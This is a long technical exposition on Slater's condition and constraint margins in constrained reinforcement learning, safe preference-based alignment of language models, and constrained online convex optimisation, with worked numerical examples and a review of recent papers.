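Suppose a point x̃ satisfies the true constraint with margin ν, and the estimated constraint is within e of the true one everywhere. Then the estimate at x̃ is at most −ν + e, so x̃ has a margin of at least ν − e in the estimated problem. The same bound holds from the estimated problem to the true one. If e = 0.05, a point with margin 0.2 in either problem has a margin of at least 0.15 in the other.

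If the true problem has a strictly feasible point, the estimated problem has one too as long as the estimate is accurate enough at that point, which the analyst can fix before seeing any data. Vaswani and colleagues use the policy with the highest true constraint total, which exceeds the required level by a margin ζ. Their algorithm raises the required level by a small amount Δ, and they need the estimate of this policy's total to be within ζ/2 − Δ of the truth. The estimated problem then has a margin of at least ζ/2, which bounds its multipliers. With ζ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, an error of up to 0.4 is small enough. This argument assumes that the true problem has a margin, so showing that it has one requires different evidence.

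A strictly feasible point in the estimated problem can justify assuming that the true problem has one, but the learner picks the point after seeing the estimates and tends to pick one whose estimate is too favourable. Suppose ten policies all sit exactly at the constraint threshold, and the learner estimates their values independently. A test that wrongly passes each policy as strictly feasible 5% of the time will wrongly pass at least one of the ten about 40% of the time. The learner therefore needs an error bound that covers every policy it might pick, or fresh data on the one it did pick.

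### A certificate from preference data

Latham and Moharrami turn this second direction into a test that they call a Slater certificate. From the fixed dataset of the protected group's choices, the learner fits a model of the group's welfare, whose average has to stay above a threshold. It then considers the policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated welfare. The certificate is

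estimated value of this policy − threshold − confidence radius.

If the lower confidence bound on the policy's slack is positive, then with the stated probability Slater's condition holds with at least that margin. Latham and Moharrami derive the confidence radius from a single confidence region for the model's parameters, so it remains valid even though the learner used the same data to choose the policy.

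Suppose the threshold is 0.60. The last row of the table also assumes that the radius holds for every policy.

| Estimated value | Radius | Certificate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Some policy has a margin of at least 0.07 |
| 0.72 | 0.15 | −0.03 | Undecided |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.15 | No policy meets the threshold |

In the second row, the true value could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.87, so the condition may well hold, but the learner doesn't have enough data to show it. If the estimate stayed at 0.72, the radius would have to fall below 0.12. Since the radius shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, this would take about 1.6 times as many comparisons. In the third row, no policy has an estimated value above 0.50, so none can have a true value above 0.55.

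A true margin of more than twice the radius always produces a certificate, because the estimate can be too low by up to one radius and the test subtracts another. Latham and Moharrami use this in a cautious version of their algorithm, which raises the threshold by one radius before solving the problem. If it finds no policy strictly above the raised threshold, it stops and reports this instead of returning a policy without a guarantee.

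The certificate also bounds the multiplier. Suppose the certified policy scores an estimated 0.5 below the unconstrained optimum on the objective, and estimated objective rewards may be off by 0.05, so the gap may be off by 0.1. The true multiplier is then at most (0.5 + 0.1)/0.07, or about 8.6. The algorithm runs on the estimated problem, where the margin is 0.12, so its interval for the multiplier has to extend to 0.5/0.12, or about 4.2.

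With several protected groups, a single policy has to be strictly above every threshold. The best policy for one group may be bad for another, so the learner has to look for the policy with the largest minimum slack across the groups.

Latham and Moharrami fitted models of safety and helpfulness to about 74,000 comparisons between chatbot responses. They then maximised estimated safety subject to a minimum estimated helpfulness, with two candidate responses to each prompt. They set the minimum 70% of the way from the reference policy's estimated helpfulness to the highest achievable, so the estimated problem has a strictly feasible policy. The reference policy scores −0.887 and the minimum is −0.647, so the most helpful policy scores about −0.545, which exceeds the minimum by about 0.10.

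That margin applies only to the estimated problem, and the experiment includes no certificate for the true one. The paper's main formula for the confidence radius could not have given one. The radius grows exponentially with a bound B on the size of the model's parameters, because when people almost always prefer one response, their choices reveal little about how much better it is. The fitted parameters had a size of about 116. At B = 116 the exponential factor is above 10^100, so the formula gives only the trivial bound that two rewards between −B and B differ by at most 232. A certificate would have needed a radius below 0.10. The formula is a worst-case bound, and the actual error could be far smaller.

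### Estimating the size of the margin

With a simulator, a learner can estimate the largest margin itself. Vaswani and colleagues do this by treating the constraint reward as an ordinary reward and finding the policy with the highest total. The margin ζ is that total minus the required level b. The difficulty is deciding how many samples to take, since the accuracy needed depends on ζ. Their procedure makes repeated attempts:

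1. Set a target accuracy, starting with the largest possible total, 1/(1 − γ).
2. Take enough samples to estimate the highest constraint total to within the target, with high probability.
3. Stop if the estimated margin is at least nine times the target. Otherwise halve the target and repeat.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1. The targets are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. In the seventh round the target is 0.156, so the estimated margin is at most 1.156. This is less than nine times the target, so the procedure continues. In the eighth round the target is 0.078, so the estimate is at least 0.92. This exceeds the required 0.70, and the procedure stops with an estimate between 0.92 and 1.08. The algorithm only needs an estimate within a factor of 2.

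Each round takes about four times as many samples as the one before, so the last accounts for about three quarters of the total. With S states and A actions, the total is of order SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²), up to logarithms. With 100 states and 10 actions, this is 1 million samples for ζ = 1 and 100 million for ζ = 0.1. In both cases it is 1/400 of the number needed for exact satisfaction with a reward error of 0.5, so estimating the margin first requires relatively few extra samples.

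However, this procedure cannot establish that a margin exists. If ζ = 0, the estimated margin never reaches nine times the target, so the procedure keeps sampling. A learner who stops after some round still learns that the margin is below ten times the last target. The published stopping rule also uses the absolute value of the estimated margin, so if every policy falls short of the required level, the procedure stops and returns the shortfall as if it were a margin. Checking the sign of the estimate fixes this.

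### Preferences do not fix the zero

Pairwise choices identify only differences in welfare, so the certificate depends on where zero is set in the model. Adding 0.2 to every estimated welfare raises the certificate from 0.07 to 0.27, and subtracting 0.2 lowers it to −0.13, but neither shift changes the predicted choices.

Latham and Moharrami's model computes welfare as a weighted sum of known features with no free constant, so the choice of features determines where zero lies. People's choices between pairs of responses cannot correct it. In the experiment the features come from a text-embedding model, so a welfare of zero has no particular meaning for people. Latham and Moharrami note that whoever sets the threshold must use the same calibrated scale as the rewards.

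*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) learns each constraint's reward from comparisons without fixing its zero point, subtracts a threshold, and requires the average to be nonnegative. Adding a constant to a reward does not change how well it fits the comparisons, so whether a strictly feasible policy exists can depend on an arbitrary constant produced by the fitting procedure.

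Liu, Kline and Wei, like Chen and colleagues, fix the zero with yes-or-no judgements, in their case of whether a single conversation is harmless. They model each judgement as a comparison with an imaginary conversation at the limit, so a conversation at the limit gets a yes half the time. The estimated margin still depends on the link function assumed between harmlessness and answers. If 73% of people call a conversation harmless, a logistic curve puts it 1.0 above the limit, but a curve twice as steep puts it only 0.5 above. Designers who assume the wrong curve could believe the margin is twice its true size.

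### Errors that more data does not remove

A confidence radius covers errors due to limited data, provided that the model has the right form. Suppose no linear model can represent the protected group's true welfare, and the best-fitting one gives the chosen policy a value of 0.72 when its true value is 0.58. As data accumulate, the estimate settles at 0.72 and the radius shrinks towards 0. If the threshold is 0.60, the certificate rises towards 0.12 even though the policy is infeasible.

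Latham and Moharrami state that error bounds for a misspecified model must include its approximation error, which need not vanish with more preference data. If this error could be as large as 0.10, an estimate of 0.72 can never certify a slack of more than 0.02. If it could be 0.14, no amount of data will produce a certificate. The learner also makes this problem more likely by choosing the response with the highest estimated welfare, which favours responses that the model overrates.

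Testing the chosen policy directly removes the need to rely on the model. If the constraint concerns the share of acceptable responses, about 400 independent judgements of the policy's responses give that share to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. In the example, the measured share would be close to 0.58, and there would be no certificate. The test requires new data, which a learner with a fixed dataset doesn't have, and its result applies only to prompts like those tested.

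### Strictly feasible policies outside the trained class

Slater's condition for a CMDP usually requires that some policy, out of all possible policies, is strictly feasible. Ding and colleagues state it this way, as do Li, Ju and Shroff, and both papers show that training a restricted class of policies adds an error. The restricted class may contain no strictly feasible policy even if one exists outside it.

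In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model's weights unchanged and choose among the responses it produces, scoring each by its reward minus λ times its cost. One way to do this is best-of-N, which samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Their theory assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists among the distributions that never give a response the original model could not produce.

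Suppose the model gives a harmless reply to a certain kind of prompt 10% of the time, and that at most 20% of replies may be harmful. A policy that always gave a harmless reply would have a margin of 0.2. When a scoring rule chooses among N = 8 samples, however, all eight are harmful 43% of the time, so no scoring rule can meet the limit. Meeting it requires at least 16 samples, which bring this share down to 18.5%.

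A policy class that excludes a known strictly feasible policy may still contain another one. Suppose the known policy has margin ν. Any policy in the class whose expected cost is within *a* of the known policy's is also strictly feasible if *a* < ν, with a margin of at least ν − *a*. For example, a neural network router may be unable to choose the quick judge, which costs 1, with certainty. If 1% of the time it chooses the reasoning judge, which costs 11.2, its average cost is 1.10. With a budget of 2, the margin falls only from 1 to 0.90, but with a budget of 1.05 this router is not feasible.

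Even then a duality gap is possible, because the rewards and costs that a neural-network class can achieve need not form a convex set.

### Constraints that change during training

Some training methods revise the constraint while the policy learns. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, analyse a method with two loops. The outer loop adjusts the reward and the constraint, and the inner loop trains a policy on them. In one of their applications, the outer loop refits models of helpfulness and harm to people's preferences about the current policy's responses.

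Each new version is a new problem with its own multiplier. Saxena and Aggarwal therefore assume a uniform margin, meaning one positive number c such that, for every setting of the outer loop's parameters, some policy has a margin of at least c. They can then keep the multiplier between 0 and 4R/((1 − γ)c) throughout, where R bounds the reward per step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the upper end is 80 for c = 0.5 and 800 for c = 0.05. A strictly feasible policy for every version would not be enough, because the margins could be positive but shrink towards zero (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on), and then no fixed interval might contain all the multipliers.

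The assumption covers every setting of the parameters, including ones that training never reaches. A flexible harm model could easily violate it, for example by rating every response as too harmful. The designer can prevent this by giving the policy a fallback action with a fixed score that the outer loop cannot change. If the constraint requires a nonnegative discounted total and the fallback always scores 0.1 per step, then choosing it forever gives a margin of 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.9. The margin then exists by design, as in the routing problem, but the fallback's score is not learned from the data.

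### Constraints inferred from safe demonstrations

Lindner and colleagues take all mixtures of the demonstrations as their safe set. They describe each policy by its expected totals of d features, such as the time a driver spends close to other cars and the time spent above a certain speed. The true costs are unknown weighted sums of these features, so a policy is safe if its feature totals lie in the convex hull of the demonstrations' totals. Each flat side of the hull gives a linear inequality. Lindner and colleagues use these inequalities as the constraints of a new CMDP, which a learner can solve for any new reward.

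Suppose three drivers have feature totals of (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5). Their convex hull is the triangle where the first total is at least 1, the second is at least 1, and the two add up to at most 6. Following each driver a third of the time gives (7/3, 7/3), which satisfies each inequality with 4/3 to spare, so the new problem has a strictly feasible point.

With only the first two drivers, the hull is a line segment on which the second total equals 1. Describing it requires two opposite inequalities, and no policy satisfies both strictly. In general, the hull of demonstrations with d features has a strictly feasible point if and only if d + 1 of the demonstrations do not all lie in a common flat subset, such as a line in the plane. That means at least three demonstrations for two features and 101 for 100. (If flow equations or other identities restrict the totals that any policy can achieve,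 these count as equality constraints, and fewer demonstrations are enough.)

A hull with an interior also guarantees slack in the true constraints. Suppose a ball of radius r around a point p lies inside the hull, and a true constraint has weight vector φ. The point at distance r from p in the direction of φ is safe, and its cost is r‖φ‖ higher than at p, so the slack at p is at least r‖φ‖. In the triangle, a ball of radius 0.94 fits around (7/3, 7/3). If the true cost is the sum of the two totals, ‖φ‖ is about 1.41 and the slack is at least 1.33, whatever the limit is. Enough varied demonstrations can therefore prove Slater's condition even when the constraints are unknown. The proof requires the demonstrations to be safe and their feature totals to be known.

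The learner estimates these totals from a finite number of trajectories. Lindner and colleagues prove that, with enough trajectories, policies in the estimated hull exceed the true limits by at most ε, with high probability. The number required grows as 1/ε². A point with an inferred slack well above ε can tolerate this error, but a flat hull has no such point. They also describe a more cautious method, which keeps only the points that would be in the hull for all totals consistent with the data. For the two drivers, this method could leave no points, since a slight shift of both endpoints moves the whole segment.

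If the new reward is also a weighted sum of the same features, the best point in the hull is a corner, which is one of the demonstrations, so having an interior doesn't help the learner find better policies. The learner can improve on the demonstrators only if the reward depends on something the features leave out, such as the driver's destination.

### Who assumes the condition and who checks it

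Recent work on constrained training and steering of language models mostly assumes Slater's condition. The table lists papers from 2026 that apply it to models of human preferences.

| Work | Treatment of the condition | Source of the constraint values |
|---|---|---|
| Latham and Moharrami | Assume it, and provide a test that can confirm it | Pairwise choices |
| Liu, Kline and Wei | Assume it, and use the margin to limit the multiplier | Pairwise choices and judgements of single conversations |
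| Li, Ju and Shroff | Assume it, calling it standard | Pairwise choices, minus a threshold |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Assume it | A fixed cost model |
| Saxena and Aggarwal | Assume it with a uniform margin | Models that may change during training |

Chen and colleagues assume more than any of these, because their learner starts from a known policy that satisfies the constraints with a margin. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition holds, but for a router with a known cost, not for a model of what people consider harmful.

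For a fixed cost model, checking that a strictly feasible policy exists would often take little extra work. Chittepu and colleagues search for the multiplier λ between 0 and an upper limit Λ, using the fact that the expected cost of the corresponding policy never rises as λ increases. The learner can evaluate the policy at Λ. If its expected cost is 0.3 below the budget, it is strictly feasible for the cost model, with a margin of 0.3. If its expected cost is above the budget, either Λ is too small or no policy has a margin, and raising Λ helps to tell which.

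Two errors can affect this check. The learner estimates the expected cost by reweighting responses sampled from the original model, and at a large λ almost all the weight falls on the few responses with the lowest cost, so the estimate becomes unreliable. The cost model may also be wrong about which responses people would find harmful, and repeating the check at another λ with the same cost model cannot reveal this error.

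## Weaker conditions, and what is lost without a margin

When neither prior knowledge nor data can establish a margin, an analyst can make a weaker assumption and accept a weaker guarantee. The strong Slater condition implies Slater's condition, which implies that the multipliers stay under a common bound even as the objective changes. Such a bound implies that each single problem has a multiplier. The weakest useful assumption is that some point is feasible.

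### Strong Slater

*Decentralized Stochastic Constrained Optimization via Prox-Linearization* (Sharma, Idrees and colleagues, 2026) assumes the strong Slater condition. It requires a number ρ > 0 such that, for every point p on the boundary of the feasible set, some strictly feasible point has a margin of at least ρ times its distance from p. The strictly feasible point can depend on p. For the constraint x² ≤ 0.01, a point at distance s inside the boundary has a margin of 0.2s − s², so any ρ below 0.2 works when s is small enough.

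If the feasible set is bounded, the condition follows from the existence of a single strictly feasible point. A point with margin ν is at most the diameter R away from every boundary point, so ρ = ν/R works. The two conditions can differ on unbounded sets. Take the constraint √(x² + y²) − x − 1 ≤ 0, whose feasible set is the inside of a parabola. The point (0, 0) has a margin of 1, but the constraint's slope falls towards zero along the boundary. It is 0.63 at (4, 3), 0.15 at (84, 13) and 0.02 near (4999, 100). By convexity, ρ cannot exceed any of these slopes, so no positive ρ works.

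A small violation of a flat constraint does not guarantee that a point is close to the feasible set. Near (4999, 100), a point that violates the constraint by 0.01 can be 0.5 away from the feasible set. Under strong Slater, any point that violates the constraint by v is at most v/ρ away.

Sharma and colleagues need this because their objective may not be convex. In one of their examples, several users plan a route for a group of unmanned boats, each with its own forecasts of the ocean currents, and the constraints come from the boats' top speed. The method adds K times the worst violation to the objective. With a non-convex objective, the penalised problem can have stationary points outside the feasible set, where the slopes of the objective and the penalty cancel. Under the strong Slater condition, the worst violation has a slope of at least ρ at every infeasible point, so if the objective's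 slope is at most L, any K above L/ρ rules out such points.

For a convex objective, L/ρ also bounds the sum of the multipliers. This follows from the bound Δ/ν at a strictly feasible point near the optimum, where the gap Δ is at most L times the distance to the optimum and the margin ν is at least ρ times that distance. For minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0.01, L/ρ is 1/0.2 = 5, which equals the multiplier. The bound Δ/ν at the point with the largest margin was 10.

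### Assuming a multiplier instead of a margin

Sanyal and colleagues remark that they could replace Slater's condition with the assumption that a KKT point exists, meaning an optimum with multipliers that satisfy the KKT conditions. All their bounds would still hold, with the sum of the multipliers, S, in place of the ratio Δ/ν. They call this assumption weaker but harder to verify. Evaluating the constraints at a single point can confirm a margin, whereas a KKT point involves the unknown optimum.

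The earlier constraint max(0, |x| − 1) ≤ 0 has multipliers but no strictly feasible point, so the two assumptions are not equivalent. When we minimise x subject to it, S can be as small as 1.

A multiplier is enough for relaxed satisfaction of a learned constraint. Let V(x) be the worst violation at x, and suppose the learner's estimate of V is within η of the truth everywhere. The learner minimises f(x) plus K times the estimated violation. Since the true optimum has V = 0, the result x̂ satisfies

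f(x̂) + K·V(x̂) ≤ p* + 2Kη.

This is a near-solution with error τ = 2Kη, so V(x̂) is at most 2Kη/(K − S). With K = 2S, the violation is at most 4η and the objective is at most 4Sη above the optimum. With S = 1 and η = 0.01, both bounds are 0.04. This argument works for every η, whereas the earlier argument with a margin required η ≤ ν.

A learner that does not know S can start with a small K and double it until the estimated violation is at most 5η. This happens by the time K reaches 2S, and the true violation is then at most 6η. But to guarantee zero violation, the learner would have to aim for a point that is inside the limit by at least its estimation error, and no such point exists without a margin.

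### Online decisions with random constraints

Researchers have studied what is lost without a margin most fully in constrained online convex optimisation. In each round t, a learner picks a point x_t from a known bounded convex set and only then learns the convex loss function f_t and convex constraint function g_t. In *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) let the losses vary arbitrarily but assume the constraint functions are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A point x is feasible if the expected value of g_t(x) is at most 0.

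Suppose a shop buys x units of advertising a day, where x is between 0 and 2. The price per unit is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, and the shop wants to spend at most 1 a day on average. Then g_t(x) is the day's price times x, minus 1, and its expected value is x − 1. If each unit brings in one sale, the best feasible amount is x* = 1.

Two totals measure the learner's performance over T rounds:

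- The regret is the sum of f_t(x_t) − f_t(x*), where x* is the best fixed feasible point. It measures how much the learner lost by not playing x* throughout.
- The violation is the sum of g_t(x_t), so slack in one round offsets violation in another, as in the CMDP totals.

A regret of order √T means that the average loss per round approaches that of x*. Over 10,000 rounds, a regret of 100 is 0.01 per round.

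### How a margin pulls the multiplier down

A simplified version shows what each assumption contributes. The loss f and the constraint g are the same in every round, and the learner sees them in advance. The loss varies by at most F, and |g| is at most G. The learner keeps a running total Q, which starts at 0, changes by g(x_t) in each round and never drops below 0. In each round it picks the x_t that minimises √T·f(x) + Q_t g(x). This is the primal-dual loop with a multiplier of Q_t/√T, a step size of 1/√T and no upper limit on the multiplier. The violation is at most the final Q, so a bound on Q also bounds the violation.

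Since x_t is a minimiser, comparing it with any other point x gives

Q_t g(x_t) ≤ √T(f(x) − f(x_t)) + Q_t g(x).

With a margin, we can choose a strictly feasible point x with g(x) ≤ −ν. The right-hand side is then at most √T·F − νQ_t. Whenever Q_t exceeds √T·F/ν, this bound is negative, so g(x_t) is negative and Q falls. This is called negative drift, and it keeps Q below √T·F/ν + G.

If a multiplier λ\* exists but there is no margin, we can take x to be the optimum x\*. The multiplier guarantees that f(x\*) − f(x_t) ≤ λ\*g(x_t), so Q_t g(x_t) ≤ √T·λ\*g(x_t). If Q_t is above √T·λ\*, then g(x_t) ≤ 0 and Q stops rising.

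**With only a feasible point**, the same comparison gives Q_t g(x_t) ≤ √T·F. This bound no longer forces Q to fall, but it limits the increase in Q² to 2√T·F + G² per round, so Q rises more slowly as it grows.

The table shows the resulting limits on the total violation for F = G = 1.

| What the analyst can assume | Limit on the violation | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A margin of 0.5 | √T·F/ν + G | 201 | 2,001 |
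| A margin of 0.01 | √T·F/ν + G | 10,001 | 100,001 |
| A multiplier of 1 | √T·λ* + G | 101 | 1,001 |
| Only a feasible point | √(T(2√T·F + G²)) | 1,418 | 44,733 |

The regret is at most G²√T/2 in every row. With a margin of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the limit on violation is useless, because even a learner that broke the constraint as badly as possible in every round would satisfy it, with a total violation of 10,000. The limit in the bottom row grows as T^(3/4), so the violation per round still goes to zero, but more slowly. Some of that slowdown actually occurs, since this learner's violation grows as T^(2/3) when we minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0, a problem with no multiplier.

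Hao Yu, Michael Neely and Xiaohan Wei proved the version with a margin in 2017 for random constraints and changing losses. Their learner cannot see the functions in advance and takes one small step per round, so the downward pull on Q appears only over several rounds. Over t₀ rounds, the expected change in Q²/2 is at most about −νt₀Q plus a constant. The regret is of order √T and the violation is of order √T/ν.

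In 2020 Wei and colleagues replaced the margin with a weaker condition, the sequential existence of Lagrange multipliers, which requires a single bound on the multipliers that holds at all times, however the losses change. A margin of ν guarantees such a bound, because the multipliers are at most F/ν for every loss that varies by at most F. Under the weaker condition, the constant in the violation bound depends on the multiplier bound instead of the margin.

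### A regulariser in place of the margin

Yu, Lee and Lee remove both assumptions. Their learner needs to know the diameter R of the set it chooses from, a bound L on the slopes of all the functions and a bound G on the size of the constraint values. It does not need to know T or any margin. In round t it does the following:

1. It plays x_t and observes f_t and g_t.
2. It computes a weight for the constraint, w_t = a_t·e^(a_t Q_t). The rate a_t is the smallest of 1/(12G√t), 1/(24RL) and 1.
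3. It takes a step from x_t against the slope of f_t + w_t g_t, and projects the result back onto the set.
4. It updates the running total to Q_{t+1} = Q_t + g_t(x_t) − r_t.

The new element is r_t, the regulariser. Write W_t for the square root of w_1² + … + w_t², with W_0 = 0. Then

r_t = 12a_t G² + 4RL(W_t − W_{t−1})/w_t.

To see why this works, start with the cost of learning by small steps. The standard analysis of gradient steps bounds the loss by the diameter times the root of the summed squared slopes. The slope of f_t + w_t g_t can be as large as L(1 + w_t), so the analysis gives

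regret + Σ w_t g_t(x_t) ≤ Σ w_t g_t(x*) + 2RL√T + 2RL·W_T + R.

The term with W_T causes the trouble. If the weights blow up, so does W_T, and without a margin nothing pulls the weights down.

Next, the quantity e^(a_t Q_t) − 1 tracks how large the running total has become. Yu and colleagues show that in each round it rises by at most w_t(g_t(x_t) − r_t/2), plus small terms that add up to about log T. Adding these increases to the inequality cancels the sum of w_t g_t(x_t) and leaves −½Σ w_t r_t on the right. By the choice of r_t, the sum ½Σ w_t r_t is at least

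2RL·Σ(W_t − W_{t−1}) = 2RL·W_T,

which is exactly enough to remove the troublesome term.

That leaves Σ w_t g_t(x*). The weight w_t depends only on earlier rounds and g_t is a fresh draw, so each term has an expected value of at most 0. In expectation, therefore,

regret + e^(aQ) ≤ 2RL√T + log T + 2 + R,

where a and Q are the values after the last round. The exponential is positive, so the expected regret is of order √T.

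The same inequality limits Q. The regret can't be below −RLT, since no round can gain more than RL over x*. So the expected value of e^(aQ) is at most of order T, and taking logarithms puts Q at order (1/a)·log T, or G√T·log T. The exponential is used because it turns a very weak bound into a useful one. The violation equals Q plus the sum of the r_t, because the update subtracted them. Yu and colleagues show that this sum is of order √(T log T), so the expected violation is of order √T·log T.

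The regulariser acts as an artificial margin. Subtracting r_t makes the running total behave as though the limit in round t were r_t instead of 0, so meeting the original limit exactly counts as having slack. If the weights stayed constant and R = L = 1, the second part of r_t would be about 2/√t, which is 0.2 in round 100 and 0.002 in round 1,000,000. This margin leads to extra violation, as does the margin that the relaxed methods for CMDPs create by loosening the limit at the start.

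The constants are large. With R = L = G = 1 and a million rounds, the proof bounds the expected regret by about 2,017, or 0.002 per round, and the expected violation by about 213,000, or 0.21 per round. At 10,000 rounds the violation bound exceeds 10,000, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst-case bounds and the algorithm may do much better, but a margin of 0.5 is still useful.

Yu and colleagues also prove a version that holds with high probability instead of on average. Here Σ w_t g_t(x*) can be positive by chance, but with high probability it is at most G·W_T times a slowly growing factor, so a somewhat larger r_t cancels it too. If the losses are strongly convex, the regret falls to order log T, while the violation stays at √T·log T.

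Because the constraint is convex, the average of the points x_t has an expected violation of at most the total violation divided by T. A learner who wants one final answer can therefore use this average, which satisfies the constraint in expectation up to a tolerance of order log T/√T.

### Constraints that an adversary chooses

Earlier work achieved similar rates without a margin, but with a weaker benchmark. In the adversarial setting, the constraint functions, like the losses, can change arbitrarily, and the learner competes with the best fixed point that satisfies the constraint in every round. In 2024, Sinha and Vaze obtained a regret of order √T and a violation of order √T·log T. Their violation adds up only the excesses, so slack in one round does not offset an excess in another.

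Yu and colleagues explain why the proof doesn't carry over to random constraints. Sinha and Vaze's running total adds only the positive part of g_t(x_t), so it never falls, which lets the analysis absorb the term with W_T without a regulariser. But the proof also needs the positive part of g_t(x*) to be zero in every round, and a point that is feasible only on average doesn't meet this condition.

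In the advertising example, x* = 1 costs 1.2 on half of the days, which is 0.2 over the limit. Only x ≤ 0.83 meets the limit at both prices. A learner whose summed daily excesses grow more slowly than T has to stay at or near 0.83 on almost every day. It does well against the benchmark of 0.83, but it makes about 0.17 fewer sales a day than x* = 1, or about 1,700 fewer over 10,000 days. If the price could occasionally reach 10, only x ≤ 0.1 would meet the limit every day, even if the average price stayed at 1.

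The strict benchmark is there for a reason. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that when an adversary chooses the constraints, no learner can keep both the regret and the violation growing more slowly than T against a benchmark that is feasible only on average. A small example shows the trap. The learner picks x between 0 and 1. In the first half of the rounds, it earns x and uses up x of its allowance. In the second half it earns nothing, and one of two things happens:

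- Each round gives back x of the allowance. Playing x = 1 throughout is then feasible on average and earns T/2.
- Nothing more happens. Only x = 0 is then feasible, and it earns nothing.

The learner has to choose its first-half actions before it knows which of the two cases it faces. If it plays y on average in the first half, its regret is (1 − y)T/2 in one case and its violation is yT/2 in the other, so at least one of these is T/4 or more. This problem doesn't arise with random constraints, because the second half resembles the first.

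A learner can still secure a fraction of the best reward against the benchmark that is feasible on average, but the fraction depends on the margin. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback*, Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2025) study CMDPs with episodes of H steps, where the learner sees only the rewards and costs along its own path. Under adversarial constraints, their algorithm keeps the violation to order √T and secures a fraction ν/(H + ν) of the best reward, where ν is the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraints of every episode. This matches the fraction achieved by an earlier algorithm of theirs. With H = 10 and ν = 1, the fraction is 1/11, and it goes to zero as ν does.

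### A margin too small for the number of rounds

A positive margin ν can be too small to improve the violation bound. The bound √T/ν, which uses the margin, is worse than the margin-free bound T^(3/4) whenever ν is below T^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 rounds and 0.01 for 100 million.

Stradi and colleagues take this seriously. Most analyses treat the margin as a constant and put 1/ν into the bound, while theirs covers every value of ν and their algorithm does not need to know it. When the constraints are random, the algorithm has a regret and a violation of order √T, up to logarithms, provided that

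ν ≥ H√(112m)/T^(1/8),

where m is the number of constraints and T the number of episodes. If the margin is smaller than this, or zero, both totals are of order T^(3/4).

The algorithm keeps each multiplier between 0 and T^(1/4). Above the threshold this limit has no effect, since the multipliers stay bounded without it. Below the threshold it causes the slower rate. Over T rounds, a primal-dual loop whose multiplier can reach U loses about U√T in reward, which is T^(3/4) for U = T^(1/4). Even if no multiplier exists, the inequality for near-solutions, f(x) + U·V(x) ≤ p* + τ, limits the violation per round to (F + τ)/U, where F is the range of the objective. The total violation is then at most of order T^(3/4).

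With one constraint, the condition requires at least 112⁴ episodes (about 157 million) even when the margin takes its largest possible value, H, and about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ when the margin is H/10. In most applications, therefore, only the T^(3/4) guarantee applies. The threshold comes from the proof, and the algorithm may well reach the faster rate much earlier.

### Duality without a margin

Strong duality can hold without a margin when the problem has enough linear structure. For example, the theorem of Yu and colleagues on long-run average rewards needs a feasible policy but no margin. Its proof handles separately the case where no policy exceeds the required level of the constraint reward. In that case, the feasible occupancy measures are those that meet this level with equality, and they form a face of the polytope of occupancy measures. A linear objective attains its maximum over this face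 at a corner. Every corner of the face is also a corner of the whole polytope, and stationary policies achieve all of the polytope's corners.

The earlier two-room example illustrates this case. The agent starts in room 1 and earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays in room 2 and a constraint reward of 1 for each step it stays in room 1. If the required average constraint reward is 1, the agent has to stay in room 1 forever, so no policy has a margin and the best reward is 0. With multiplier λ, staying in room 1 is worth 0 and staying in room 2 is worth 1 − λ, so the dual function is also 0 for every λ ≥ 1.

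Duality doesn't bound the size of the multiplier. Suppose that staying in room 2 earns a constraint reward of 0.999 instead of 0. With multiplier λ, staying there is worth 1 − 0.001λ, and the smallest multiplier is 1,000. Each problem of this kind has a finite multiplier, but no single bound holds for all of them, and a learner that has to estimate the constraint rewards can't tell which problem it faces.

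This is why the online algorithm in the same paper still needs a known margin ν, which lets it keep the multiplier between 0 and 2/ν. If the starting state affects both the total reward and the total constraint reward by at most 1 under the best policy, the leading terms of the bounds are, up to logarithms, (1 + 4/ν)T^(2/3) for regret and (4 + ν)T^(2/3) for violation. Reducing the margin from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore multiplies the regret term by 9 and leaves the violation term almost unchanged.

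### Exact satisfaction is out of reach

Suppose a learner must choose between two actions. One meets the constraint exactly, with a constraint value of 0, and the other violates it by a small amount d. The learner measures each action n times, with noise of standard deviation 1, and picks the one that looks better. With n = 200 and d = 0.1, it picks the wrong action 16% of the time, for an expected violation of 0.016. With n = 20,000 it almost never makes this mistake at d = 0.1, but it still errs 16% of the time at d = 0.01. For any n, some d leaves a 16% chance of violating the constraint. Adding an action with a margin would solve this, since the learner could pick that one.

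Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, turn this idea into a theorem about learning from a fixed dataset. Their CMDP has one constraint and no reward, so the learner only has to satisfy the constraint. In each of S states, the learner has two actions. The right action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, and the wrong action makes the bad state slightly more likely. Time in the good state counts +1 towards the constraint total, time in the bad state counts −1, and the total has to be at least 0. Only one policy satisfies the constraint, because taking the right action in all S states gives a total of exactly 0 and any chance of a wrong action in any of them makes the total negative.

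The learner has N recorded steps. Chen, Zhang and Wen make the difference between the two actions so small that N steps cannot reveal the right action in most of the states. They prove that for every algorithm there is a problem of this kind in which the expected violation is at least of order

√(SC/((1 − γ)³N)),

or 1/(1 − γ) if that is smaller. Here γ is the discount factor, and C measures how thinly the dataset covers the situations that the safe policy visits. With S = 20, C = 2 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives 0.2 for a million steps and 0.02 for 100 million, before constants. More data shrinks the violation but never guarantees that it is zero.

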